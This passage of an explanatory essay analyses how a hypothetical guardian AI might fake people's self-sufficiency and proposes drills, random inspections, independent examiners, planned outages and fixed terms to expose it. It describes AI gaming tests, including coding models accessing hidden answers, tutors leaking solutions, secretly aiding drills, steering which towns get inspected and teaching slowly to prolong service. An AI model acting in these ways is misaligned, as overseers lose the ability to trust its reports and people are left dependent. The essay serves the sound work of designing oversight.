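Williams and colleagues tried adding safety training and using other models to filter out bad conversations. These measures helped in some settings, but in others they led to subtler manipulation or to better results on safety tests without much change in behaviour. The experiment used a 2024 model, and the researchers wrote the instructions that determined what simulated users would reward. It shows what training on such ratings can produce but does not estimate how many real people would give them.

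### Written rules and the preference model

Developers no longer rely on ratings alone. Anthropic has a written constitution for Claude, and OpenAI has a Model Spec. Sharma and colleagues note that training often includes artificial examples generated from such documents. If a document includes a rule against encouraging dependence, examples generated from it can counteract users' ratings. Anthropic (2026) also lists tests of user wellbeing among its safety evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6.

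The conversation study can't show how well such rules work, because its sample dates from December 2025 and the version of the constitution it cites appeared in January 2026. In the rated conversations, signs of the three dangers became more common during 2025, with a sharp rise around June. Sharma and colleagues couldn't determine why. Possible causes include changes in the models, in who left ratings and in what users were willing to disclose.

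The researchers did test one step between people's ratings and the finished assistant. Developers often train a preference model to predict which answers people will prefer, then use its predictions as a reward. The researchers had a Claude model write 3,600 conversations that invited the assistant to confirm a claim or take over a decision, and kept the 360 most likely to draw a disempowering answer. They then generated 32 answers to each and picked the ones that a standard preference model rated highest. Selecting answers this way did not change the share of disempowering answers much.

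For Claude, then, this step didn't amplify the preference in users' ratings, although the pump example suggests it would. The preference model had learned to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, which may have partly offset that preference. But it didn't steer the assistant away from disempowering answers either. The researchers recommend preference models that explicitly reward answers which leave people more able to direct their own lives.

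### From a model's own tests to tests of people

GPT-5.6 Sol and the other coding models cheated on tests of their own ability, whereas a guardian would have to falsify a test of other people's ability to train them for independence only in form. The closest existing case is the AI tutors that gave away answers, but their students were simulated.

A mandate would narrow this gap, because it would turn the households' results into the guardian's score. A model that accesses a hidden answer changes its surroundings so that the grader records a pass. A guardian that trims the chlorine does much the same, except that its surroundings include people. The inference that today's reward hacking would carry over to such a drill is open to doubt. Householders can talk to the examiners, and some might notice that the water pressure never fell. Developers would presumably also train a guardian more carefully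 than a coding assistant.

The evidence on approval doesn't show an AI keeping people dependent so that they won't switch it off. Most of the troubling conversations began with a user asking for a verdict or a script, and Claude's users could close the window, ask a friend or switch to another assistant. People under a guardian AI would have no rival service to turn to, so they might rate it highly because they were afraid to be without it.

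## Tests and mandate terms that could expose hollow compliance

A mandate could require withdrawal tests on unfamiliar problems, unannounced drills, independent examiners, regular outages and a fixed term for the guardian. Nobody has tried any of these on an AI with a guardian's abilities, so the evidence comes from clinics, hospitals, offices and software companies.

### Withdrawal tests on unfamiliar problems

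Testing people without the AI, on a problem they haven't rehearsed, prevents them from relying on hidden support or memorised answers. The retest with the AI tutor's words hidden did this on a small scale. In a town, examiners would have to disconnect the guardian's controllers by hand and perhaps bring a pump that wasn't covered in the lessons.

Examiners also need a baseline from before the guardian took over the work, because a single result can't show whether people have gained or lost ability. A study listed in *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) made such a comparison for colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths that can turn into bowel cancer. It compared doctors' detection rates in 795 examinations done without AI before their clinics introduced it and 648 done without it afterwards. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) reports that the rate fell by 21 percent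 in relative terms and that the 19 doctors were experienced. Every patient was a new case, so the doctors couldn't rehearse. But the study was observational, and something other than AI may have changed between the two periods.

In the fraction experiment described earlier, Liu and colleagues also compared each person's later results with a first test taken before using the AI. Those who had asked the AI for answers did worse than they had on the first test.

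People can get through a short withdrawal of AI by postponing the work they use it for. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, asked ten heavy users of AI chatbots in South Korea to work without them for four days and keep a diary. One put tasks off until the study was over and stopped polishing her English in emails to her professor. Another said she wouldn't have taken part if she'd had a coding assignment that week. A town could likewise postpone operations and repairs during a four-day drill and seem more self-sufficient than it is. A longer drill would also give people time to adapt. Some participants asked colleagues for help and found them more useful than the chatbot.

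### Unannounced drills in randomly chosen places

A guardian can't choose a valley full of retired engineers if the examiners draw lots. Random selection also lets them learn a good deal from a few tests. Suppose 10 percent of communities are unprepared. The chance that one randomly chosen community is prepared is 0.9, so the chance that 30 tests all miss the problem is

0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04, or about 4 percent.

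This figure is nearly the same whether there are a thousand communities or a million. It depends heavily on how common the problem is.

| Communities that are unprepared | Chance that 30 random tests miss all of them |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 4% |
| 5% | 21% |
| 1% | 74% |

Thirty passes are good evidence that fewer than about one community in ten is unprepared. In a world of 8 billion people, that could still leave hundreds of millions without clean water.

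This calculation holds only if the guardian can't learn or influence which communities the examiners test. If it learns half the list in advance and makes sure those communities pass, only 15 tests remain informative, and the chance of missing the problem rises from 4 to 21 percent. If it does this for the whole list, the examiners will find nothing.

Keeping the list secret would be difficult. Examiners could choose a community at random on the morning of the drill, but they would still have to travel, and a guardian that manages trains and phone networks would see where they were going. It could also influence the choice without lying. If a drill needs safe weather, the guardian could truthfully report every storm risk in unprepared places and fewer of the risks elsewhere. The examiners would need a rule that a community stays on the list if its drill is postponed.

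### Hospital deaths during inspection weeks

People can still change their behaviour once examiners arrive, even when the visit is a surprise. The Joint Commission, an accrediting body, inspects American hospitals without notice and can withdraw accreditation from poor performers. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared patients admitted during inspection weeks with those admitted in the three weeks before and after. It used records from 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012, covering patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans.

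| Hospitals | Died within 30 days, inspection weeks | Died within 30 days, other weeks | Difference after adjusting for patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7.03% | 7.21% | −0.12 points |
| Major teaching hospitals | 5.93% | 6.41% | −0.38 points |

The adjusted difference for all hospitals is about 290 fewer deaths among the 244,787 patients admitted during inspection weeks. This difference is small, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.22 to −0.01 percentage points, so the true effect could be close to zero. When the researchers reshuffled the inspection dates at random 1,000 times, the real dates showed a larger fall in deaths than 99.5 percent of the reshuffled ones.

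Miller's *Under Scrutiny*, Harvard Medical School's account of the study, reports that most of the safety measures inspectors look at, such as infections caught in hospital, didn't improve. The researchers suspect that the improvement they did see came from staff being more alert, but they don't know. That improvement faded soon after the inspectors left.

The study is evidence that observed performance can differ from ordinary performance even when nobody knows the date in advance. Householders might also prime a pump more carefully with an examiner beside them than alone at night. Comparing the drill week with neighbouring weeks is also useful, because water quality will usually be worse that week if the drill really removes the guardian. A town whose water is just as good may be very well prepared, or it may still be getting help, and examiners should find out which.

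### Examiners who don't rely on the guardian

Examiners can detect hidden support only if they have evidence that the guardian doesn't control. The League of Nations' commissioners mostly read what the governing powers sent them. Examiners of a guardian would need their own pressure gauges, water tests and radios, and the right to enter a waterworks without asking permission.

Adding examiners helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three examiners misses hidden support in 20 percent of drills. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss it in 0.2³, or 0.8 percent, of drills. But if they all read the same pressure sensor and the guardian runs it, all three can miss it in 20 percent of drills. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns more generally that safeguards may fail together if they share a model, a data source or a mistaken assumption, so their independence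 needs investigating.

Using a second AI as the examiner wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, because it might have learned from the same data as the guardian or get all its information about the drill from the guardian's cameras. Human examiners would need to be able to run a waterworks without the guardian, and after a generation of reliable service few people would know how. The examiners would have to practise constantly, perhaps by operating a small waterworks that the guardian never touches.

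### Planned outages

In chaos engineering, software engineers deliberately disable parts of a live system to see whether the rest keeps working. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) describes how Netflix does this. A program called Chaos Monkey shuts down randomly chosen servers, but only during working hours, when engineers can respond quickly. All of Netflix's engineers now design their services to survive the loss of a server.

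A yearly drill mainly lets the authorities measure how prepared people are. Frequent outages also give people a daily reason to prepare, because anyone who relies entirely on one server will soon have a broken product to fix.

Google had a problem closer to the guardian's when one of its internal services, Chubby, failed so rarely that other teams built products that couldn't run without it. Its engineers began switching Chubby off on purpose in any quarter when it hadn't failed enough, which exposed new dependencies soon after teams added them. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter on how the company manages its services, describes a wider policy of exceeding a reliability target "but not by much", partly to avoid wasting money. A mandate could set a similar limit. If it allowed the guardian's water service to run at most 99 percent of the time, people would have to manage without it for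 about three and a half days a year.

When a Netflix server stops during a test, other software takes over the work. This shows that the company has spare machines, but not that its staff could do the work by hand. A town could similarly survive an outage by switching to a second AI, which would be no use if the same fault destroyed both.

Real outages also hurt people. Electricity companies in dry parts of the United States now cut power during high winds to prevent wildfires. The Conversation's *Planned blackouts to fight fires are becoming more common* (2025) reports that these cuts can last for days, whereas an ordinary power failure averages about two hours. A 2019 analysis of Placer County, California, found that the cuts had harmed 70 percent of local businesses.

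*Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of the method in software engineering, reports that several writers have similar reservations about experiments on live systems. Others recommend starting small and limiting the number of customers affected. Netflix sometimes makes a minor service, such as the one that remembers where a viewer stopped watching, appear broken to a small group of users. It then compares the number of videos started by that group and by a control group. Examiners could cut off the guardian's help to 100 randomly chosen households and compare them with 100 others, though the guardian would soon detect which households had been cut off.

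Test outages have to continue, because old results become less useful as the system changes. Once a month, Netflix runs its largest exercise, which simulates the loss of a whole region's servers.

### A practice quota and the capability equation

A mandate could also require people to do a fixed share of their tasks without AI. Park and colleagues modelled this practice quota with an equation for how human ability changes over time:

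dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

Here H is ability, from 0 for none to 1 for full competence, and D is the share of tasks people delegate to the AI. People learn at a rate α from the tasks they still do themselves, and forget at a rate β in proportion to how much they delegate. The constant ε, set at 0.01, lets people who have completely lost a skill start learning it again.

In the model, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when others around them delegate. Park and colleagues simulated 100 people with a highly capable AI and several quotas.

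| Tasks done without AI by rule | Long-run ability |
|---|---|
| No rule | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.22 |
| 20% | 0.31 |
| 30% | 0.42 |
| 40% | 0.53 |

The 20 percent quota, which is one day in a five-day week, preserves 92 percent more ability than having no rule, but people still end up with less than a third of full competence. In a related simulation, random AI failures also kept people in practice. Ability was 0.13 if the AI never failed and 0.35 if it was unavailable a quarter of the time.

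The equation can also illustrate what hidden support would do to a quota. Assume that people forget at a tenth of the rate at which they learn, and hold delegation fixed. Ability settles where learning and forgetting balance. As long as it stays well above zero, this is roughly

H ≈ 1 − (β/α) × D/(1 − D).

With delegation at 80 percent, people hand over four tasks for every one they do, and the exact equation gives a long-run ability of 0.61. If the guardian secretly supports half of the remaining practice, the records still show people doing 20 percent of the work, but they do only 10 percent themselves and hand over nine tasks for every one. Their long-run ability then falls by about three quarters, to 0.15.

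This is only an illustration, because the model's numbers are weakly calibrated. Its simulations set the forgetting rate at 0.6 times the learning rate, so delegating 80 percent of tasks leaves ability near 0.01 even if nobody cheats. People would have to do 60 percent of their tasks themselves to stay at 0.61. Park and colleagues derived each skill's forgetting rate from a single measured decline, and they acknowledge that matching one measurement does not test the model. They also fitted the equation to school mathematics scores from 15 countries, but many other things could have caused those scores to fall.

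The paper's warning that lost ability is almost impossible to recover looks too strong. According to the supplement, people who start from nothing and stop using AI would need about 2,000 time steps to reach half of full competence, but solving the equation gives about 92. The model supports the general idea that people need regular practice and that faked practice is harmful, but an authority can't use it to choose a quota.

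A quota also allows hollow compliance, because it only counts tasks. People could meet it by doing the easiest fifth of their work and leaving every difficult diagnosis to the guardian.

### Terms that don't depend on the results

With a fixed term, the authority sets the guardian's length of service and resources in advance, and test results change neither. The guardian then gains nothing by faking passes or teaching slowly.

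But a fixed term, like the builder's fixed fee, gives the guardian no reason to teach. It might not stop the cheating either, since one of the AI tutors kept giving away solutions after this had stopped improving its score. The authority could therefore add a strict rule that the guardian must disclose any help it gives during a test, and penalise it for concealing help but never for a low score. Designers might give the guardian a reason to teach by making it plan for its own failure, as Heitzig and Potham proposed.

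It would be hard to prevent the test results from having any effect on the guardian. Low scores should lead the authority to order more training and drills, and a guardian that considers drills dangerous would have a reason to prevent that. Developers might also use the scores to choose between versions of the guardian, which would again reward high scores during development.

A fixed term may end before people are ready, just as the American contractors left while the Afghan air force still needed them. If the authority extends the term whenever people fail, the guardian can stay longer by teaching badly. Handing over to a different AI on the fixed date would protect people without rewarding the old guardian, but they would still depend on an AI.

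### Safe drills and real withdrawals

A harder problem for all these tests is that a safe drill keeps the guardian on call, so it doesn't show how people would cope if no help could come. People may take risks or give up sooner because they expect a rescue, and the guardian may step in before they have time to solve the problem. Actually withdrawing the guardian avoids this but exposes people to the dangers it exists to prevent.

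No sensible authority would switch the guardian off worldwide for a week every year as a test, because the test could kill an enormous number of people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without the guardian a catastrophe killing a billion people would happen once every 50 years on average. A week without it would then cause an expected 385,000 deaths, not counting people who died for lack of clean water or medical care. The risk would be much higher if terrorists knew the date.

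In a partial test, examiners could disconnect the guardian from one region's pumps, clinics and other everyday services while it continued to watch for pandemics and other global threats. To test separately whether people could notice an outbreak, they could send human-run laboratories unlabelled samples containing a harmless stand-in for a new virus.

Withdrawing the guardian from one region for a week doesn't show how people would cope if every region lost theirs, because that region can still buy food and spare parts from its neighbours. Netflix's simulated regional outages have the same limitation. Netflix redirects customers' requests to regions that are still running, which it couldn't do if every region failed at once. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly argues that applying the results of recovery exercises to a civilisation-scale disaster requires assumptions about which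 resources would survive and which systems depend on each other.

Testing services separately also misses combinations. A town might manage one month without the guardian's electricity and another without its pumps, but fail if both stopped together. Ten services can be paired in 45 ways, and there are 1,023 combinations of one or more, far too many to try.

Partial tests are still useful because they can reveal failure, even though they can't prove success. A town that can't produce clean water for three days, while its neighbours are healthy and its hospitals are working, is very unlikely to manage it for a year without healthy neighbours or working hospitals. An authority that finds this out can store water and train more people. Each test also gives people some of the practice they need.

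Keeping the guardian on call does less damage to the evidence if every rescue is recorded. The hundred-household drill would then show 30 households that succeeded alone, 65 that the guardian helped and 5 that failed. Examiners would know that at least 30 households could cope alone and that the 65 hadn't yet shown they could. To keep the guardian from stepping in too early, the mandate could let the households or the examiners decide when to call it, except when someone is about to die.

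An authority could begin by withdrawing the guardian from a few households for a day and move to whole towns for a week as people improve, stopping where the expected deaths outweigh what it would learn. It should also plan for longer and wider absences than it has tested. If no region has ever gone more than a week without the guardian, the authority should store more than a week's food, even if people scored perfectly on every test.
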